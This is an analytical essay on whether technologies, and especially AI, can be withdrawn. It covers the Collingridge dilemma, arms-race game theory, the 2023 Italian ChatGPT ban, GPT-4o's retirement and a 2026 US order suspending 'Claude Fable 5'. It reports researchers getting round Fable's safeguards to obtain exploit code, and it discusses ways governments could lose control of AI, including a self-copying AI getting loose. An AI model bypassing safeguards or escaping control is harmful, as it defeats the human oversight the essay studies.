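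Kelly gives three reasons why a widely used technology is hard to roll back. The first is momentum. The American electricity grid, for example, still uses the voltages and frequencies that engineers had settled on by 1900. The second is that technologies create needs for further technologies. Textile machines needed coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and moving all these goods required railways, which used still more iron and coal. The third is that engineers deliberately make machines that require less human control, such as a rice cooker that turns itself on.

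Kelly's fourth reason, which he considers the most important, is that complex systems organise themselves into stable parts, which then serve as building blocks for something more complex. He borrows a fable from the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One adds the pieces one at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the telephone. The other assembles groups of ten pieces, then combines the groups, so he loses very little at each interruption. If the telephone rings often, the first watchmaker needs thousands of times as long as the second. Technology is built the second way, so a setback destroys only the latest layer.

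The growth of needs is a real obstacle, because withdrawing one technology can disable others that rely on it. Self-operation is a weak one, since a person can still unplug the rice cooker. The modularity described in the watchmaker argument may even make withdrawal easier, because a technology made of separate parts can survive the loss of one, as refrigerators did when CFCs were phased out. Kelly's argument explains why societies don't return to the Stone Age, but it doesn't show that they must keep any particular invention.

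Kelly quotes the historian David Nye to support his point about needs, but Nye rejects the larger theory. Reviewing Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* for American Scientist (2011), Nye objects that tools want nothing and lie idle until people decide how to use them. He calls Kelly's idea of a single worldwide system of technology so broad that it "can define nothing". He also considers belief in inevitable progress dangerous, because people who hold it will see little point in regulation.

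Nye also offers counterexamples, since showing that a belief is dangerous does not show that it is false. The Maya, Aztecs and Incas did not develop the wheel, which counts against the idea that inventions arrive in a fixed order. But his only example of a society giving up a technology is Japan's supposed abandonment of the gun, which historians have refuted. His review is therefore more convincing against the claim that inventions are inevitable than against Kelly's observation that people rarely give them up.

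### The Collingridge dilemma

In Arthur's model, changing course is easiest at the beginning, but people may have no reason to do so then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

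Much of that work was about escaping the dilemma. Since nobody can foresee every harm, Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct. He recommended keeping several technical options available so that no single one becomes indispensable. According to Genus and Stirling, this favours systems made of many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure.

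Regulators have often done better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history clearly refutes the dilemma's most extreme form, in which control always comes too early or too late. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. If a new kind of factory releases a well-known pollutant, for example, regulators can predict the effects without understanding the factory. Many environmental successes since the 1970s were of this type. Regulation usually arrived late, after millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but it did catch up.

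Nuclear power is a harder test, because Collingridge considered it the clearest example of his dilemma. Its accidents are rare and hard to predict, yet engineers have kept the damage low with several layers of protection. The article attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 later cancer deaths to the worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

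The article also identifies cases where control remains difficult, including harms that arise in a previously unknown way, harms that depend on how people and governments react, and technologies with broad, loosely defined abilities. Artificial intelligence fits the last description well and probably fits the other two. Late control works only if serious damage doesn't happen first. The article counts the environmental record as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse suddenly in the meantime.

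A technology can stay in wide use even when people know it is harmful. Doctors warned about leaded petrol from the start, and it still took a century to disappear. Sandberg observes that attempts to ban something usually need a strong interest group behind them. But the people a technology will later harm rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

### Rivals who will not stop

Even a government that understands a danger early may hesitate to act alone. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge warned that banning a technology would only let someone else get it first. He argued that every advance in automation brings too great a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, for a ban to hold, and that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it.

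The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more general account, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves and use tools in many ways, but they also compete. Those that adopt whatever brings wealth and military power tend to overtake the others or force them to imitate. Over time, competition determines which technologies prevail, whether or not anyone likes the result. Dafoe presents this as a tendency that is most visible on a large scale. A single community may have plenty of freedom over a few decades, much more than rival states have over several centuries.

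Japan fits this account, since its rulers could let gunmaking stagnate in peacetime but no longer could once American warships arrived. The theory also implies that restraint should be easy when a technology brings little advantage, as with military weather control.

A simple game shows how rivalry can produce an outcome nobody wants. Two countries, North and South, each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. The first number in each cell is North's payoff and the second is South's.

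| | South holds back | South builds |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

North and South each get 3 if both countries hold back and 1 if both build, so both prefer joint restraint to a race. But North does better by building whatever South does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if South holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if South builds. The same is true for South, so both build and each gets 1. A promise to hold back changes nothing if neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

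Now suppose the countries agree to hold back and let inspectors in. The inspectors discover a secret programme with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to build too. A country that cheats gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3*p* on average. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, so cheating is worse on average whenever *p* is greater than one third. The agreement can therefore hold even if inspectors miss almost two thirds of secret programmes.

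Inspectors must catch a larger share of cheats when building alone is worth more. If it is worth 10 instead of 4, they must catch more than 78 percent, and if it is worth 100, about 98 percent. They must also catch them early, because discovering a programme doesn't deter cheating if the other country can no longer catch up. A technology that gives its first owner a large and lasting lead is therefore the hardest to restrain by agreement.

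A race can continue even when good inspection could verify an agreement, because a country that expects its rival to build is still better off building. To end the race, governments have to move together from the stable situation in which they all build to the one in which none do.

Vinge's claim about "deadly fear" is weaker than it looks, because real fear would change the payoffs. If the technology threatens whoever builds it, building alone might be worth only 2. Neither country would then want to build while the other held back, and each would build only if it suspected the other was building. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence. Vinge's conclusion holds if governments see the technology mainly as a prize, or if they disagree about the danger.

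### Does everything possible eventually get built?

If somebody is always willing to develop a banned technology, every ban may only delay it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea more precisely in his technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes and discusses. It holds that people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

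The conjecture applies unless development ceases. A pause followed by a restart does not count as ceasing, and neither does a ban in one country while others carry on. Under the conjecture, such measures change only when a capability arrives. A permanent, worldwide halt would count, so the conjecture does not imply that technology is unstoppable.

The conjecture is also about capabilities, not particular devices. If Betamax had beaten VHS, buyers would still have been able to record television at home. Arthur's model and the conjecture are therefore compatible if chance determines only which version of a technology wins. Even if the conjecture is true, people could build something, regret it and withdraw it, because obtaining a capability is different from keeping it in use.

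Sandberg supports the conjecture with examples of ideas that people realised long after they were first imagined. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine with a rotating screw centuries before the helicopter. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computing machines in the 1820s, and most of one was built by 1991. These examples are suggestive, but Sandberg chose them because the ideas came true. A fair test would also count ideas that have not been realised, though even those could not refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline.

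The conjecture cannot literally cover every possible machine. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and materials are finite, so some fairly simple devices will never exist. Sandberg thinks this objection misses the point, which is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that someone wanted, even if only an individual or a small group wanted it.

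He considers it lucky that nuclear weapons require rare materials and expensive factories. A similarly powerful weapon that people could make from household ingredients might have ended civilisation. He expects that someone will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide, because large populations always include a few people who will do what everyone else refuses to do.

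A ban on a technology is much more likely to fail when many groups are able to build it. Suppose each capable group has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of building a forbidden technology. With three such groups, the chance that none of them does so in fifty years is 0.999 to the power of 150, or about 86 percent. With 100 groups, it is less than 1 percent. A ban that holds while only a few governments can afford the technology may fail once universities and companies can afford it too.

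Sandberg sees the danger as a good reason to work together to keep the conjecture from coming true. Even if every capability eventually arrives, the order is not fixed, and it can matter as much as the final set. He argues that vaccines could have been developed before the first long sea voyages, and could then have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas.

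## Can AI systems already in use be withdrawn?

Companies and governments have already withdrawn AI systems that people were using. These cases show how fast a system can disappear, what its users turn to and whether they come back, but they were too limited to show what would happen if a society gave up AI altogether.

| System withdrawn | Who decided | How long | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
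| ChatGPT, in Italy | Italian data protection authority | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Some specialised AI tools, and ChatGPT itself through workarounds |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | A few days in August 2025, then permanently from 13 February 2026 | OpenAI's newer models |
| Claude Fable 5, worldwide | Anthropic, because of a US government order | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Anthropic's older models and those of its rivals |

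### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. Because the block came suddenly and applied to only one country, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere in Europe who still had access.

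The first comparison, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared before the ban had ended. It studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. This figure counts only releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. On an average day 2.4 percent of the programmers published a release, and the ban lowered this share by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among programmers who named a company or other organisation in their profiles, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

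The two economists later replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users and the first four working days after the weekend on which the ban began. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found no significant overall change in output, except that Italians resolved fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Without ChatGPT, users with newer accounts were more likely to contribute on a given day, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes.

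Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and then returned to its earlier level. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

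The studies measure different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did any work of a given kind on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues added up each week's new projects, saved code changes and proposals. Someone who went from ten changes a day to five would count as just as active as before in the first study, but half as productive in the second.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, since four days may be too short to reveal an effect on software projects. But their own weekly estimates show the largest drop, about 8 percent, in the first week, which fits that explanation poorly. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky found a similar pattern when they used counts. The disagreement about beginners remains unresolved, but neither later study found anything like a general collapse in output.

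Many Italians looked for ways round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study recorded a jump in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, list the 25 searches related to ChatGPT that rose most, 11 of which mention VPNs. They conclude that banning a disruptive technology is likely to be ineffective, based on such searches and about 15,000 posts on the social network X, many of them hostile to the ban. The evidence is thin, because people who searched for a workaround may not have used one, and the researchers selected the posts partly by looking for words such as "VPN" and "block".

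Evidence from finance suggests that the ban did reduce use. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used AI-text detection and found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier study by the same group (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by around 9 percent during the ban. This is a surprisingly large effect for the temporary loss of a four-month-old chatbot. Investors may have taken the ban as a sign of future regulation.

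### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI voluntarily removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model in ChatGPT, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, many because they preferred its warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

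That figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because users of the free version could no longer select it. Still, the six months between the two withdrawals gave people time to get used to the newer models, much as a phase-out would. When OpenAI withdrew the product, it also kept the underlying model available to outside software developers.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

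The US government forced a much larger withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to block every foreign national from using both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

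The programmer Simon Willison was testing Fable about once a minute that evening. The model replied to a greeting just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, but a minute later the same request produced an error message that recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model (Willison, 2026). The company had taken less than five hours to withdraw a product that it said was used by hundreds of millions of people.

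The directive's legal basis was much less certain than its technical effect. The Commerce Department had acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world, however, was unprecedented.

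The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

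Anthropic and the government explained the order differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including some from its rivals, and all could produce the same demonstration.

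Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. Anthropic's tests weaken the case for an emergency order based on the Amazon report, but they would not resolve a broader worry about what else people might get the model to do.

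On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The models returned to the earlier status quo, which is how Bove describes the result, but the relationship between the government and AI companies changed. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit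 the dissemination of the models".

### Where Fable's users went

Most of the programmers who lost Fable seem to have moved to Anthropic's next-best model. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 people who had used Fable during its first three days. Anthropic's programming tool can label work with the model that helped produce it, and Hua used these labels to see which models people had used for their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

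| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| First three days after release | 82.3% |
| During the suspension | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July, after its return | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6 percent of the pull requests named Opus 4.8. The weak recovery in July doesn't prove that people had stopped wanting Fable. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. The new filter also sent the requests it blocked to Opus 4.8. Some people who try a model in its first three days are just curious.

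Business spending suggests the same. Willison quotes figures from Ramp, which provides credit cards to businesses, on what its customers spent on Anthropic's models in July. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0 percent and the older Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3 percent, with Fable in third place. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular.

Hua also looked for an effect on the work itself, using 8,908 developers who had never used Fable as a comparison group. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that became part of a project within a week by 1.4 percentage points, which was well within the margin of error. Fable users also did not slow down during the suspension, when they opened an average of 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the model's release.

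The study shows that people kept working, but its measures could easily have missed a real loss. About 93 percent of the group's pull requests had succeeded even before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had approved 95 percent themselves, so a programmer who wrote worse code without Fable and then approved it would count as equally successful.

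Hua's figures on model choice cover only work done with Anthropic's tools, so they don't measure how many people switched to a rival. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, to look for such switching. Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7 percent.

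The post attributes this mainly to the ban, but Z.ai launched a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at a tenth of Fable's price, which would probably have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's share had been only 19.1 percent in the week before Fable appeared, so half of the apparent loss reversed a brief rise.

These users had a close substitute immediately, unlike Sri Lanka's farmers when their government banned fertiliser, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if all advanced models were withdrawn at once. The withdrawal may also have made the next one less effective. The blog post reports that keeping backup models from several providers, once a way to save money, had become a necessity. Businesses that do this will lose less if a government withdraws one model, but they will also be ready to move to a model that no government can switch off.

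### Models that anyone can download

Z.ai cannot switch off other people's copies of GLM-5.2, because it published the model's weights. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, states that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and run it where nobody is monitoring its use.

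Copies of a trained model are hard to control because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors might find every site that could train such a model but would have far more trouble finding every machine that could run one. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. Even then, Barnett argues, it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

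A popular open-weight model meets none of Anders Sandberg's three conditions for a successful ban, because people can hide it easily, many people want it, and no single authority controls it. By Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard, its release is practically irreversible, since no motivated group could find and destroy every copy.

Widespread use of a model can fade, however, because people abandon old models when better ones appear. Before GLM-5.2 came out, its predecessor GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day on OpenRouter. Traffic briefly jumped to 345 billion during the launch, then settled at around 30 billion within days. Such a decline only helps a government that accepts people using the newer model.

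Companies that build products on an open-weight model may find it harder to stop using the model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese models from American businesses would take years. Their examples of companies using such models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

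Their warning is a forecast by politicians who favour early restrictions. Fable's users changed models quickly, which seems to conflict with the warning, but they only had to select another model from the same company. A business that has adapted a model to its own data must choose a replacement, adapt that too and test its products again. This lock-in makes a delay of years plausible for large companies, though probably not for every user. Even complete removal would cover only businesses that obey the rules, and the files would still exist elsewhere.

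### Proving that a model is gone

Anthropic could restore Fable in a day because it had kept the weights. If a company instead deleted a dangerous closed model, a rival government might want proof. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem and counts it among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

AI systems are hard to withdraw partly because ordinary training produces many copies. Developers run many copies of a model on different chips at once, and they regularly save snapshots of its weights, called checkpoints, in case something goes wrong. The weights are also easy to store, since those of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

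The more copies of a system exist, the harder it is to destroy them all. If training left 1,000 copies, and inspectors had a 99.9 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, their chance of destroying them all would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the copies are independent, but a developer who wanted to keep one would hide it deliberately, making the inspectors' task harder still.

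A tamper-proof record of every copy would help but might not be enough. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct data by measuring the electricity a chip uses or the radio waves it gives off, without leaving an entry in any log. Barnett points out that the developer, whose honesty the inspectors are trying to check, could do this much more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware in its own building.

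Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 in the air, but a copy of an AI model on a disconnected drive emits nothing. The copy might become detectable only when someone runs it, so a government that doubted that a model had been deleted would have to watch for signs of use, possibly on quite small groups of chips. It would also have to allow for copies taken before the monitoring began.

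## Could a singularity be stopped or undone once machines do the inventing?

Human engineers designed every AI system that a company or government has withdrawn so far. In a singularity, AI systems would design their own successors, and the pace of development would no longer depend on people. How much people could reverse would depend on whether they tried before AI could automate AI research, while it was doing so, or after humans had lost control.

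In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention as "defeaters" that might prevent such a process. A war might destroy the chip factories, researchers might not want to build such machines, or governments might forbid them. He treated diminishing returns as a separate obstacle, which corresponds to *r* falling below 1 in Good's loop. Chalmers applied the list to any intelligent system that can create another, whether human or artificial. So once machines do the research, human researchers losing interest would no longer do much to stop the process. The machines would have to lose interest too, or someone would have to stop them.

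### How much AI research machines do now

AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies. People still make most of the important research decisions, and the evidence conflicts on whether progress has sped up.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research as of October, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. It also reports that an internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30 percent was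 not statistically significant, but a few months of data could easily fail to reveal a real speed-up of that size.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident a few weeks later. He credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, with the recent leap in the company's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he did not explain how DeepMind uses it and that he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, has to justify spending about $205 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure, so its executives have a reason to describe progress in dramatic terms. The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, but they don't cover what has happened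 since.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The tests also favour tasks with easily checked answers.

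Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. He also noted the evaluators' conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

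Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these quick polls very weak evidence, and even a large gain for individuals could mean a modest one for the company. Suppose AI does half of the research work 12 times as fast, and the other half takes as long as before. Research then takes 54 percent of the original time (1/2 + 1/24), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If people did only a tenth of the work, it would go 5.7 times as fast, and if they did none, 12 times. The human steps that slow research down also give people opportunities to stop it, and in this example the pace rises most steeply as those opportunities disappear.

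One of those human steps is deciding which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill separately from programming. They had models design experiments for eight research problems, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, coded and ran them. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked under the same conditions. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

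The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, however, have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Models now reach a good result much sooner, but their best results are not improving any faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to verify.

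AI agents do worse when their answers can't be scored automatically. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The experiment covered only two cases, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging.

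Company data fall between these results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. In October they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

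The disagreement about the future is largely about *r*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers whether AI could keep improving itself by making better use of a fixed stock of chips. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thinks a large feedback loop of this kind has a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

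The available data can't settle this question, but they show that automation is under way and incomplete, so most of the options that exist before automation are still open.

### Before machines can automate AI research

As long as AI research needs people and very large numbers of chips, governments can stop further development by restricting both. They would have to cooperate, since no company or country wants to stop alone. But the industry is unusually easy to find. Barnett points out that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Fairly few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a secret programme would have difficulty hiring them without anyone noticing.

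At this stage a company can also withdraw a closed model, and a halt to development would be less disruptive because people could keep using existing models. Uninvention is far less likely. Anthropic's cuts suggest that some of the best training methods are secret and partly tacit, but thousands of published papers describe the rest.

Barnett's analysis examines how long these options last. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each one is. It uses the term "catastrophically dangerous" very broadly, for any model that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop such a model, or do either after someone modified it.

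| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers evade the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; nobody deters or punishes violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical change makes agreement harder |
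| Almost impossible to reverse | Training keeps becoming more efficient; new methods make training limits ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; such a model's weights become public or someone steals them; a dangerous AI that can run and copy itself without people gets loose |

Most of the reversible pathways are political decisions, which later governments can change. The almost irreversible ones involve knowledge or files, which spread easily and are hard to destroy. But a reversible failure can lead to an irreversible one. If states refuse inspection for ten years before accepting it, somebody may train a dangerous model in the meantime. Barnett marks eight of the other 14 pathways as possible direct causes of that outcome.

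The ratings are one researcher's judgments and are not backed by a numerical test. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more capable AI, and the analysis recommends acting early. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a voluntary slowdown, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Erdil, Trump and Huang were not responding to Barnett's ratings.

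Developing a dangerous model is rated almost irreversible mainly because nobody can yet prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A government willing to accept weaker evidence could still have the model deleted, and better methods of proof might change the rating. The rating for training efficiency is less likely to change, because nobody can make people forget a published method.

Training efficiency determines how many chips a government has to watch. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at those rates, training an equally capable model in the same length of time a year from now would take between about 1,700 and 33,000 of the same chips.

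| Yearly fall in chips needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 33,000 | about 3,700 | about 410 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 60-fold | about 1,700 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips and might still find one with 410, but nobody could inspect every place that might hold a single chip.

The real numbers would probably fall more slowly at the bottom of the table. Each chip in Jaffe and Sherburn's study has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a leading open-weight model's terabyte of weights would take 13 of them, unless researchers also made the model much smaller. The gains may also shrink if researchers can no longer test new methods on large clusters. But even at the slowest rate, a limit on chips alone would weaken every year, so Barnett expects that a halt of more than a few months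 would also have to restrict some research.

### While machines are doing the research

Governments can restrict human researchers by interviewing them, following their movements and noticing when they disappear into a secret programme. These methods don't work on an AI system that does research by itself. Stopping development would then mean controlling inference as well as training. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone.

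The experiments may still need a lot of computing power, which would give governments some control. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, good judgment multiplies the value of each hour on a chip, so a laboratory with no chips for experiments would gain nothing from it. If a government cut an automated laboratory's experimental computing to a hundredth, the laboratory would regain its old pace once this multiplier had grown a hundredfold. That would take about 20 months if the multiplier kept doubling every three months, but almost eight years at the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months. The faster trend rests on less than a year of data and eight problems, and the cut itself would slow the research that raises the multiplier.

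AI researchers also become harder to withdraw as human researchers come to rely on them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. The question was hypothetical and the researchers like these tools, but a company that gave up such agents while its rivals kept them would expect to fall behind. Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September. Anthropic's data end in October, too soon to show whether the company slowed down.

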